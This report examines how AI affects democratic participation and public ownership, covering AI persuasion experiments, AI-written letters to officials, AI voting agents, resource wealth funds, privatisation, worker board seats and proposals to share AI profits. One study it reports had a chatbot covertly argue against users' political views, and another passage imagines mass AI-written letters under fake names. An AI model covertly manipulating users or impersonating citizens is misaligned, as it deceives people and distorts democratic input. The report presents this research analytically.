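Members of the public have also helped write principles used to train an AI model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles using Polis. Anthropic then trained one model on the principles that had broad support and another on principles its staff had written. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described the trial in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

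The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model with the public's principles showed less social bias.

Anthropic did not have to use any of the results. It later added one principle from the research, on respecting disability rights, to the set it used for its Claude 3 models. The participants therefore changed a small decision, but they had no way to object to what Anthropic left out.

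### AI that persuades

AI could also weaken citizens' ability to form their own views. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it. The table gives the average change in agreement, in points out of 100, relative to people who chatted about something non-political.

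| Human persuaders | Change they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance. After about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind it.

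The AI won mostly by providing more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were bad at noticing the inaccuracies.

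In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and an AI raised it by 21p.

The effects faded, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision participants made about four and a half months later.

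All these participants had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for other things. They recruited 3,160 registered voters, gave them four weeks to get used to a new chatbot, and then divided them into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

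The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which could be due to chance, although a more sensitive three-question scale detected a small effect.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people covertly. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the chatbot did raise it, a typical conversation contained 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People in the covert group were also more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it.

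The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. But even among people whose chatbot had a chance to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey, covert persuasion had less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

These results are fairly reassuring about one way AI owners could gain power, which is by secretly influencing people's opinions. Several AI executives have discussed basic income, and most Americans have no fixed opinion on it, so it should have been an easy subject for such influence. A company could train a model to argue harder or raise politics more often, but users and outside auditors would then be more likely to notice. The results are less reassuring about campaigns that can pay for people's attention. AI has made persuasive conversation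 cheap, but someone still has to get voters to spend time on it, and Hackenburg's conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

### AI-written letters to officials

Officials have limited attention too. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. The emails covered six issues, including gun control, taxes and education. Students wrote some, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest.

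Legislators answered 17.3% of the emails written by humans and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. On three issues, the response rates did not differ significantly. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so the gap has probably closed.

An honest citizen who struggles to write could benefit from this. But a letter has influence partly because someone took the trouble to write it. Suppose 150 residents write to oppose closing a library and 50 write in favour, and then a developer who wants the site sends 1,000 AI-written letters in favour under invented names. A councillor who believes them all will think supporters of the closure outnumber opponents by seven to one. A councillor who becomes suspicious and ignores all the letters will miss what the residents wrote.

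People were already using software to flood governments with comments before language models could write well. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its internet rules, and one student sent about seven million of them with a script. The manipulation was easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique, but AI can make every comment different.

AI may also make legislators' replies less meaningful. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch in which AI helped write these replies, and personalised answers increased constituents' trust. An office could use such a tool to answer everybody while reading almost nothing. Like the research on emails to legislators, these experiments measured communication and did not test whether a letter changed anyone's vote.

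### When everyone has an AI advocate

US agencies must invite comments on most proposed rules and respond to significant comments, though they don't have to agree with them. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues studied financial rules and found that wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and more successful at changing the final text. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes giving citizens an AI tool that would explain a rule and help them express their concerns in terms the agency has to address. If rich organisations succeed partly because they can afford technical drafting, a tool like this could reduce their advantage.

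But rich organisations would have AI too, and could run more of it. How much that helps them depends on how officials handle what they receive. Suppose an official has time to read 100 comments on a planning rule. A tenants' group sends 10, and a property company sends 990 through front groups.

- If the official picks comments at random, about 99 of the 100 will come from the company.
- If software first combines comments that make the same argument, the company gains only from additional arguments, and it will eventually run out of good ones.
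- If each verified resident may comment once, the company can't add comments of its own, though it can pay to persuade residents.
- If the agency instead consults a randomly selected assembly, neither side can buy a seat.

Governments could therefore limit the advantage of having more AI agents without making everyone's AI equal. They would have to check that participants are real people, which creates risks for privacy and for people without documents.

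Equal access to AI advocates would still leave power with the companies that supply them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. If the leading models made a weak case for public ownership of AI companies, tenants and billionaires would get equally poor help arguing for it. Open-weight models would give people an alternative.

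None of these experiments tested a well-funded AI advocate against a poorly funded one, and research on whether AI-assisted comments change decisions has only begun. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) audits how the US Environmental Protection Agency responds to comments, obligation by obligation, and *DOCKET* (2026) is a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed rules. The officials in such studies still depend on citizens' work and taxes, so a persuasive comment might achieve less if AI did most of the production.

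A more radical idea is to let AI take part on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for their users, because tools like the Habermas Machine still require people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) considers personal agents that could vote in their owners' place. It found that language models predicted preferences more accurately for people who were younger, liberal or more educated.

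Such differences could change the result of a vote. Suppose 100 graduates all support a proposal and 100 non-graduates all oppose it. If agents vote correctly for 90% of the graduates but only 75% of the non-graduates, the proposal gets 90 + 25 = 115 votes in favour and 85 against. Everyone would still have one vote, but the graduates would win a vote that would otherwise have been tied.

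## What past attempts to spread ownership achieved

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, while Norway spends its oil wealth on public services. In the 1990s Russia and the Czech Republic gave shares in state companies to millions of people, most of whom soon had no say in those companies. Germany gave workers seats on company boards without changing who owned the companies. These cases show that income, ownership and control do not always go together.

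| Case | Income | Ownership | Control | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's Permanent Fund | A yearly payment | Collective, through the state | Through elected politicians | The fund did, but the formula for the payment did not |
| Norway's oil fund | Public services | Collective, through the state | Through parliament | Yes, so far |
| Russian and Czech vouchers | Little for most people | Individual shares | Mostly on paper | No |
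| German board seats | No clear rise in pay | None | A minority say in large companies | Yes, since the 1950s |

### Alaska's fund and its dividend

In 1976 Alaskans voted by about two to one to put part of the state's oil income into a Permanent Fund. The state constitution requires at least 25% of mineral royalties to go into the fund, and a later law raised this to 50% for newer leases. The fund held $89.3 billion at the end of April 2026, or about $120,000 for each resident, according to *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, a page by APFC, the state corporation that manages it.

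The fund has two parts. The state may invest the principal but may not spend it without amending the constitution. The earnings reserve holds the profits that the fund has realised, and the legislature can spend those by a simple majority. Dividends come from the reserve, under a formula set out in FindLaw's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*:

dividend = 50% × 21% × (net income over the last five years) ÷ (number of eligible residents)

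If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, 21% of that income would be $4.2 billion. Half of that, $2.1 billion, divided among 600,000 eligible people would give each person $3,500.

The legislature followed the formula for more than three decades. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, which cut the payment to $1,022. A sitting legislator and two former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the constitution protects the fund's principal but not its income, so the legislature has to approve the dividend every year and the governor can veto it. The formula remained in law, but politicians no longer had to follow it.

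Walker's veto "cratered his support among voters" (Brooks, 2022). He abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore full dividends. But full dividends did not return. The 2025 payment was $1,000, when the old formula would have given about $3,800 (Bohrer, *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*, 2025). For 2026 Dunleavy proposed $3,700 and the legislature cut it to $1,200 (Alaska Landmine, *The Sunday Minefield*, 2026), paid as a $1,000 dividend and a $200 energy payment (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026).

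Legislators kept cutting the dividend because the state had come to need the same money. Alaska has no state income or sales tax, and since 2018 it has used the fund's earnings to pay for services as well as dividends. The yearly withdrawal, which the law caps at 5% of the fund's average value, now provides about two-thirds of the state's general revenue. A larger dividend means less money for schools and roads, or a new tax. *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program* (Stone, 2026) reported that Walker, who was running for governor again, wanted to abolish the dividend after a final payment of $10,000.

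### Whether the dividend made Alaskans better guardians

Supporters of the dividend hoped that people who received money from the fund would protect the fund. Alaskans have protected the dividend. In September 1999 the governor and most Republican legislators backed a plan to trim it and spend some of the fund's earnings on public services (Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*). In an advisory vote, 83% of voters said no (Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*).

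In a 2017 survey of 1,004 Alaskan voters, 64% said they would rather raise income taxes than end the dividend, up from 29% in 1984. Economic Security Project's *What a New Survey from Alaska Can Teach Us about Public Support* (2017) also reports that 84% thought residents were entitled to equal shares as owners of the fund. The group promotes cash payments and commissioned the survey, and accepting a tax is easier in a telephone interview than at an election. Johnston's *Fiscal Policy* (2026), a summary of a public forum in Anchorage, reports Representative Will Stapp's complaint that colleagues who championed the full dividend would not publicly support the taxes needed to pay for it.

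Protecting the dividend doesn't always protect the fund, since a legislature that pays out too much will drain the reserve. A fund can also survive without a dividend. At the forum, Angela Rodell, who used to run Alaska's fund, pointed out that Texas, New Mexico and Wyoming all have large permanent funds and have never sent residents a cheque. The Texas fund dates from 1854. But Alberta, Canada, which started an oil fund in the same year as Alaska and paid no regular dividend, stopped depositing oil revenue in 1987. These cases are too few to show whether dividends help a fund survive.

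There is better evidence that the dividend gets people to vote. It arrives about a month before election day, and its size changes from year to year. *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2025) estimates from those changes that a 10% larger payment, about $190, raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among young and poor people, who usually vote less than others.

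Turnout doesn't show that voters watch the government more closely, and Alaskan politicians disagree about whether they do. Stapp argued at the forum that the dividend limits spending, because legislators have to justify every programme against money that residents would otherwise receive. Senator Robert Myers replied, in effect, that Alaskans pay so little state tax that services feel free, so few people ask whether the state runs them well. Myers's account fits the evidence from Colombia's oil towns better, though neither man offered a test of his claim.

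### What the dividend did to work and poverty

Every Alaskan can receive the dividend, so researchers cannot compare recipients with similar people in the state who got nothing. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) instead compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington. They chose the weights so that the average resembled Alaska before 1982, then tracked how the two diverged up to 2014.

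The share of people with a job was only 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, with the largest rise among married women. Jones and Marinescu suggest that the dividend led some people to work less, while the money residents spent created jobs for others. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2025), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, used changes in the dividend's size and found signs of both effects.

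The margin of error on the employment estimate runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so it can't exclude the fall of 1.7 points that Jones and Marinescu would expect if the dividend did nothing except discourage work. Alaska's dividend of $1,000 or $2,000 a year is also too small to live on, so it is a poor guide to what people would do if a dividend replaced their wages.

Without the Alaska Permanent Fund's small dividends, up to 15% of Alaskan children would live in poverty instead of 10%, according to *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (2024), although the benefit has shrunk since 2000 as inflation has eroded the dividends' value. A person who received every dividend would have collected about $54,000 over 43 years, by Johnston's account. Residents have no direct vote on how the fund invests or uses its shares. They control it only by electing legislators and the governor,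 who appoints its trustees.

### Norway's division of authority

Norway had a long-established democracy when it found oil, and its parliament kept the final say over the money. All of the state's oil revenue goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which is worth around $2 trillion. Several bodies share authority over it:

- Parliament passes the law that governs the fund, approves major changes in strategy and decides each year how much to spend.
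- The finance ministry writes the investment rules and reports to parliament on the results.
- The central bank manages the money through a specialised unit, Norges Bank Investment Management, which chooses investments within those rules.
- An independent ethics council recommends companies to exclude, and the central bank's board decides.

The fund invests only outside Norway, mainly to avoid overheating the economy at home. The rule also makes favouritism harder, because a minister who wanted the fund to rescue a factory in her constituency would first have to change a published rule in front of parliament.

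Norway's parliament adopted a guideline in 2001 that governments should on average spend no more of the fund each year than its expected return after inflation, which governments have put at 3% since 2017. Three percent of the fund's $2 trillion is $60 billion a year, or about $10,700 for each resident. Norway could therefore pay a dividend more than three times as large as any Alaska has paid.

Norway's choice to spend its oil money on public services rather than cheques to families owes more to politics than to economics. The country had built a generous welfare state before the oil money arrived, and an ageing population was going to make its pensions more expensive. The oil money goes into a general budget that nearly every adult also funds through taxes, so both sources help pay for each hospital. Economists often defend Norway's restraint by arguing that spending too much oil money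 at home would push up wages and prices and hurt exporters. This is a good reason to limit total spending, but it doesn't explain the choice of services over cheques, since families would spend a cheque at home too.

Norwegians benefit from their fund through public services, while Alaskans receive cash. A free operation is worth more than $1,000 to someone who needs it, but a healthy person may not notice the benefit. Norway's larger parties have accepted the spending guideline through many changes of government, even though money spent this way ought to be harder to defend than a dividend. Alaskans can see exactly what a cut to the dividend costs them, whereas Norwegians would have to work out which school or clinic had closed because the government took less from the fund.

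### How Norway votes its shares

Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and votes at more than 11,000 company meetings a year. It publishes its votes five days before each meeting and gives its reasons when it votes against a company's board. Neither ministers nor citizens decide how it votes at individual meetings.

To limit its own power, Norway caps its sovereign wealth fund at 10% of the voting shares in any one company, and the fund's stake is usually far smaller. In November 2025 the fund, which owned a little over 1% of Tesla, opposed a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion to Elon Musk, but the plan passed with more than 75% of the votes cast. Even a 10% stake in Meta would not be enough to win a vote against Mark Zuckerberg, who controls 60% of the votes. Norwegians collectively own part of several leading AI companies but have almost no control over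 how those companies use AI.

The fund's other way to influence companies is to sell its shares in them, but Norway has been wary of doing this to large technology companies. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions of companies on ethical grounds while a commission reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's biggest companies. A country that relies on returns from a few firms has a financial reason to tolerate what they do.

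Norway's fund has weaker legal protection than the principal of Alaska's, because Norway's constitution does not protect it and a simple majority in parliament could decide to spend much more of it. But Norwegian governments have followed a guideline more consistently than Alaskan legislators have followed a law. Norway never replaced its ordinary taxes with oil revenue, so its politicians have not had to choose each year between paying a dividend and funding schools, as Alaska's have.

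### Vouchers in Russia and the Czech Republic

After communism, reformers wanted to move thousands of state companies into private ownership quickly, but few citizens had any savings to buy them. The reformers therefore used voucher privatisation, in which citizens received vouchers, or bought them very cheaply, and could exchange them for shares.

Czechoslovakia began voucher privatization in 1992. An adult paid roughly a week's wages for a book of voucher points and used them to bid for shares. More than eight million people took part, and the Czech Republic held a second round after the country split. Russia began issuing vouchers in October 1992 to nearly all of its 148 million people, including children. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the Russian programme, said a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

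Most people lost out through some combination of early sales, scattered ownership and weak law.

Russians could sell their vouchers straight away. Consumer prices rose about twenty-five-fold in 1992, wages often came late, and few people could judge what a share in a distant factory was worth. Many sold their vouchers on the street for the price of a few bottles of vodka. The reformers allowed this because they wanted serious investors to be able to buy large stakes and supervise the managers. As a result, the people who most needed a lasting claim were the first to sell.

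People who kept their shares struggled to act together. Suppose 10,000 people own equal parts of a company and its manager steals $1 million. Each of them loses $100. A $50,000 lawsuit to recover the money would be worthwhile for the group, but no single shareholder has a reason to pay $50,000 to get back $100.

In Russia this problem helped the existing managers. Most companies chose an option that let managers and workers buy 51% of the voting shares at a low price, and together they ended up with about two-thirds of the typical company. Workers formally owned most of that stake, but managers decided who kept a job and could press workers to sell their shares or vote as told.

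Investment funds offered Czechs a promising solution to the coordination problem because they held stakes large enough to influence a company. Czechs gave the funds about 70% of their voucher points in the first round. Some of the biggest funds belonged to banks in which the state was still a major shareholder. Private promoters ran others, including Viktor Kožený's Harvard funds, which had no connection with the university and promised to return ten times the price of a voucher book.

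The people who ran these funds voted shares that other people owned. A fund manager might earn a yearly fee of 2% of the fund's value. If he adds $1 million to the value of the fund's shares, his fee rises by $20,000 a year. If he has one of the fund's companies sell a building to his own firm for $1 million less than it is worth, he gains $1 million at once. Czechs called this kind of looting "tunnelling". Kožený denied committing fraud, but a Czech court convicted him of it in his absence in 2010.

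Company insiders could also dilute other shareholders' stakes. Suppose a manager owns 300 of a company's 1,000 shares and the public owns 700. The manager has the company issue another 1,000 shares and sell them cheaply to a friend. The public's stake falls from 70% to 35%, and the manager and the friend now control the company. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova described many such schemes in a 2000 study of Russian privatisation. Some managers removed inconvenient shareholders from the share register. Courts did little to stop these abuses, and the Czech Republic had no independent securities regulator until 1998.

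### Loans for shares

Russia's oligarchs made some of their most famous acquisitions through a programme separate from the vouchers that people often blame for their rise. In late 1995 the government was short of money, and President Boris Yeltsin faced an election the following year. The government borrowed from a few well-connected banks and offered shares in a dozen or so large companies as security, including the oil company Yukos and the metals company Norilsk Nickel. The state had kept these shares, so voucher holders had never owned them.

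Participating banks also ran the auctions for the right to make the loans, and they excluded rivals. Norilsk Nickel's controlling stake went for $170.1 million, $100,000 above the minimum bid. The government did not repay the loans, and the banks sold the shares to firms they were connected to. In a 2010 reassessment, the political scientist Daniel Treisman argued that the programme's importance had been exaggerated, because many of the richest Russians had made their fortunes elsewhere and some of the stakes went to the companies' existing managers.

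The new owners were not secure either. Yukos's head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, fell out with President Vladimir Putin and was in prison by the end of 2003, and a state company later took over Yukos's main oilfields. Russian ownership had moved from the state to a few businessmen and partly back to the state, without returning to the public.

The Czech Republic remained a democracy, even though control of its companies had also become concentrated. Its citizens still had elections, the state still needed their taxes, and employers still needed their work. The voucher programmes are therefore good evidence about whether dispersed ownership lasts, but they can't show what happens to a democracy when citizens have no source of political power besides ownership.

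### Worker seats on German boards

Germany's main reform gave workers a say without giving them shares. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints the top managers and oversees their biggest decisions. A 1952 law reserved a third of the seats for workers' representatives in many companies. Since 1976 they have filled half the seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees. They still fill a third in most companies with 500 to 2,000.

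Workers can hold half the seats on a German company's board and still be outvoted. On a board of 20, the ten shareholder representatives can ultimately choose the chair, who has a second vote if the board ties, so they win if they stay united. Only coal and steel companies have equal representation without this tie-breaker, under a 1951 law.

Companies with worker seats on their boards differ from others in size and industry, so simply comparing their wages would be misleading. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, uses a legal reform to make a better comparison. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. The reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while most existing ones had to keep their worker directors. Two similar small companies could therefore have different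 boards for decades because one had registered a few weeks earlier.

Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker directors had more capital, such as machinery and buildings, and outsourced less work. Opponents of worker seats had instead predicted that owners would invest less, fearing that workers would demand the proceeds. Wages were no higher relative to what comparable workers earned elsewhere, and profitability did not clearly change. The worker directors may have cared more about keeping production in the company than about raising pay.

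Later research also found modest effects. In a 2022 review of studies from several countries, Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer concluded that worker representation had small positive effects or none on wages, job security and company performance. They suggest that board seats may matter little because the laws give workers little authority, and because unions and workplace councils already represent them. In Norway, Christine Blandhol and colleagues found that workers with board representation earned more, but mainly because their employers were larger and more unionised. The clearest German evidence comes from small companies where workers held a third of the seats, so it is a weaker guide to the largest companies, where workers hold half.

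Worker seats have nonetheless lasted for over 70 years, and Germany's constitutional court upheld the 1976 law in 1979. Companies have found ways around them, for example by converting to a European legal form before they reach 2,000 employees, which can freeze the board's current make-up. AI could weaken worker seats even where companies don't try to avoid them. A company that used AI to produce a great deal with 400 employees would usually fall below both thresholds, and the people whose work it had replaced would have no vote in it.

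### Selling, voting and protection

Letting people sell their claim has drawbacks, and so does forbidding it. Nobody in Alaska or Norway can sell a share of the fund, so a family cannot permanently lose its stake in a bad year. Children also gain a claim without inheriting or buying one, whereas a Russian born in 1995 got no voucher. But a resident who thinks the managers are incompetent cannot sell and invest the money elsewhere, and has to persuade a government to replace them. A country could let people use each year's dividend as they liked but bar them from selling or borrowing against the underlying share.

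If citizens cannot sell their shares, it matters even more who votes them. The Czech funds show the danger of poorly supervised managers with large stakes. Norway's precautions would have made tunnelling much harder, but its small stakes also leave it unable to direct a company. A public fund that owned enough of an AI company to control it would give citizens more potential influence, but a ruling party would also gain far more by capturing it. Publishing every vote would help, as would letting citizens choose some of the people who cast them, although the representatives German workers elect can still lose every contested vote.

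Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund from future governments, but politicians decide each year what to do with the income. An amendment to merge the fund's two parts into one protected account has come within one vote of reaching the ballot, Rodell said at the forum. It needs two-thirds of both chambers, and legislators disagree about whether it should guarantee a dividend, with neither side willing to support the other's version.

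Guaranteeing the old formula would also have caused problems. Representative Carolyn Hall showed the forum a chart in which paying a full dividend in the 2027 budget left nothing for most state departments, including the courts and public safety. New Mexico protects its spending more flexibly. In 2022, its voters amended the state constitution to withdraw an extra 1.25% of the state's largest fund each year, mainly for young children's education. The extra withdrawal stops automatically if the fund falls below $17 billion.

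## Proposals to give the public a stake in AI

In 2026 politicians and AI companies proposed several plans to share AI's profits with the public, from a gift of up to 5% of OpenAI to a bill that would take half of every large American AI company. Most of the plans would give people money but no say in how the companies are run. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is the only detailed one that would let a public body outvote an AI company's founders, though citizens would not cast the votes themselves. As of early December 2026, none of the plans appears to have become law or a signed agreement.

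### The Windfall Clause

In 2019 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a Windfall Clause, a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous relative to world economic output. One percent of world output is now around $1.2 trillion a year, several times the largest annual profit any company has ever made. If a company promised 20% of its profits above that amount and then made $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $160 billion, or about $20 for each person on Earth.

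A company gives up very little by signing early, because it will probably never earn that much. Once it expects to, signing becomes very expensive. The clause is therefore meant to solve the commitment problem by having companies sign a contract before anyone knows which of them will win.

OpenAI's history suggests that a company can renegotiate such a promise even when it is supposed to be binding. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. The 2025 restructuring replaced the capped stakes with ordinary stock before the non-profit had received any such returns. The non-profit got 26% of the company instead, which may turn out to be worth more. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* still lists windfall mechanisms, taxes on capital and public wealth funds among the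 ideas worth testing.

### What the Sanders bill would take

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. Its tax would apply to any company whose sales from AI exceed $200 million a year. Four kinds of business count as AI: large data centres, the chips and other hardware that go into them, robots that work at least partly without human control, and models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The tax would reach chip designers and robot makers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A threshold based on profits would have missed many of the companies covered, since most AI companies aren't yet profitable (Reason, 2026).

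Companies would pay in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a conservative think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. This would halve each existing shareholder's stake.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund. This would keep the public's half from shrinking. A company that underpaid the tax would owe 60% instead of 50%. It usually could not avoid the tax by moving its legal home abroad if the same shareholders still owned most of it.

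Companies that do more than AI would have 90 days to split in two, so that the public received a stake only in the AI business. The AI company could not lend to, own part of or share directors with a business outside AI, and no company in another line of business could own part of it. Read literally, this rule would force Amazon to give up its 14.6% of Anthropic. The 90-day deadline is far shorter than the almost two years AT&T had to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to do so in 1982.

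Opponents would challenge the tax in court. LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, published a defence of taxing AI companies in stock that cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision letting Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. That precedent helps answer the objection that taxes must be paid in cash, but it concerned a state tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a direct federal tax on property among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. Sanders's bill calls the tax an excise on AI activity, presumably to avoid this rule, and a court would have to decide whether it is one.

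### Who would vote the shares

Accounts differ on who would control the fund's votes. Before the bill's text was public, Fortune (2026) reported that the fund would give "ordinary Americans voting rights". In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wrote that the federal government would vote the shares and have equal representation on each company's board. Under the bill, an Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast all the fund's votes. Citizens would have no vote on company matters and could influence the commission only by electing the politicians who choose it.

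The president would nominate the commission's seven members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would list candidates for chair and for the members who represent labour, AI expertise and public safety. The Speaker of the House would list candidates for vice-chair and for the experts in fund management and privacy. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve for five years, could own no stake in an AI company, and could not work for one for five years afterwards.

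The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it placed on company boards could pursue these goals even if doing so reduced profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. That goes much further than the rules for public benefit corporations, which let directors decide how much weight to give profit.

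With half the shares, the commission could block a merger or anything else that needs a majority, but it could not pass a proposal without the support of at least one other shareholder. It could have more power in elections for directors, because the candidates with the most votes win. Suppose a company has 200 votes, the commission holds 100 of them, and private shareholders with ten votes don't take part. The commission's candidates would win every seat by 100 votes to 90. So the public might get much more than the equal representation that Sanders described, unless the private owners were few enough to act together.

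Dual-class stock often lets founders keep control of a company while owning a minority of its shares. The bill avoids this problem by giving the fund half of every class of share. If SpaceX's AI business kept its present share structure after a split, Elon Musk's share of the votes would fall from 85.1% to about 42.6%. He could no longer win a vote alone, but he would need only a few allies to tie. At Anthropic, the fund would presumably receive half of the special shares with which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The bill has no rule for resolving disagreements between the trust and the commission.

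One clause would bar the commission from using its votes in any way that coordinates how rival companies compete. This might prevent it from holding back models it thinks are too dangerous to release, which is what many of its supporters want most. If the commission made one company delay a new kind of model, rivals could release theirs first, but asking them all to wait might count as coordination. An ordinary safety law would avoid this problem because it would apply to every company at once.

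According to Munis (2026), Sanders had no official co-sponsors when he released the bill, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so he would have to reintroduce it in January 2027, after Democrats take over. President Trump could still veto it.

### What each person would get

Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The calculation is

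payment = 5% × (value of the fund) ÷ (number of people).

The table uses a population of 340 million and applies the same 5% to smaller stakes. The middle row relies on Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, which puts the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
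| Half of all large AI companies, by Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| Half of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI | $3.85 trillion | $193 billion | $566 |
| 5% of OpenAI, if it is worth $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

Sanders's figure must include many companies, such as chipmakers, besides the four best-known developers. It also depends on how much of Alphabet or Meta would count as an AI business after the split, and nobody knows that yet.

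The fund might have little cash to pay out. The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, but no payout could require the fund to sell shares. The cash would therefore have to come from dividends, which companies pay out of profits or savings. A company that is losing money seldom pays dividends, however much its shares are worth, and a profitable one may prefer to spend the money on data centres.

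Dividends are also an expensive way to reach the public, because a company has to pay the same amount on each share of a class. To send $350 billion to a fund that owned half their shares, AI companies would have to send another $350 billion to private shareholders. S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. If AI companies paid at the same rate, about 1.2% of their value a year, each American would get around $250 rather than $1,000.

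The fund could raise more by borrowing against its shares. This works as long as the shares' value grows faster than interest accrues on the debt, but would lead to heavy losses if they crashed. The fund could also sell shares if Congress dropped the restriction on sales, but selling 5% of them every year would roughly halve the public's holding, and its votes, in 14 years. The restriction therefore protects public control while limiting public income. That seems sensible for a bill about power, but it makes the advertised $1,000 doubtful.

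Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if they lose value. This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. If the shares fell by half, the 5% payout would too. Even a good payout would not reach people automatically, because Congress would have to approve the spending each year and could spend the money on housing or health care instead. Alaska's dividend shrank under a similar arrangement.

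### OpenAI's fund and the 5% stake

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in the spring of 2026. The paper warns that the gains from AI could "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI" (quoted in The Decoder). The fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper doesn't specify who would provide the money, saying only that policymakers and AI companies should "determine how to best seed the fund" (quoted in Futurism). Tech Policy Press called the mechanisms vague, which would be a fair criticism of a plan but perhaps not of a discussion paper that describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

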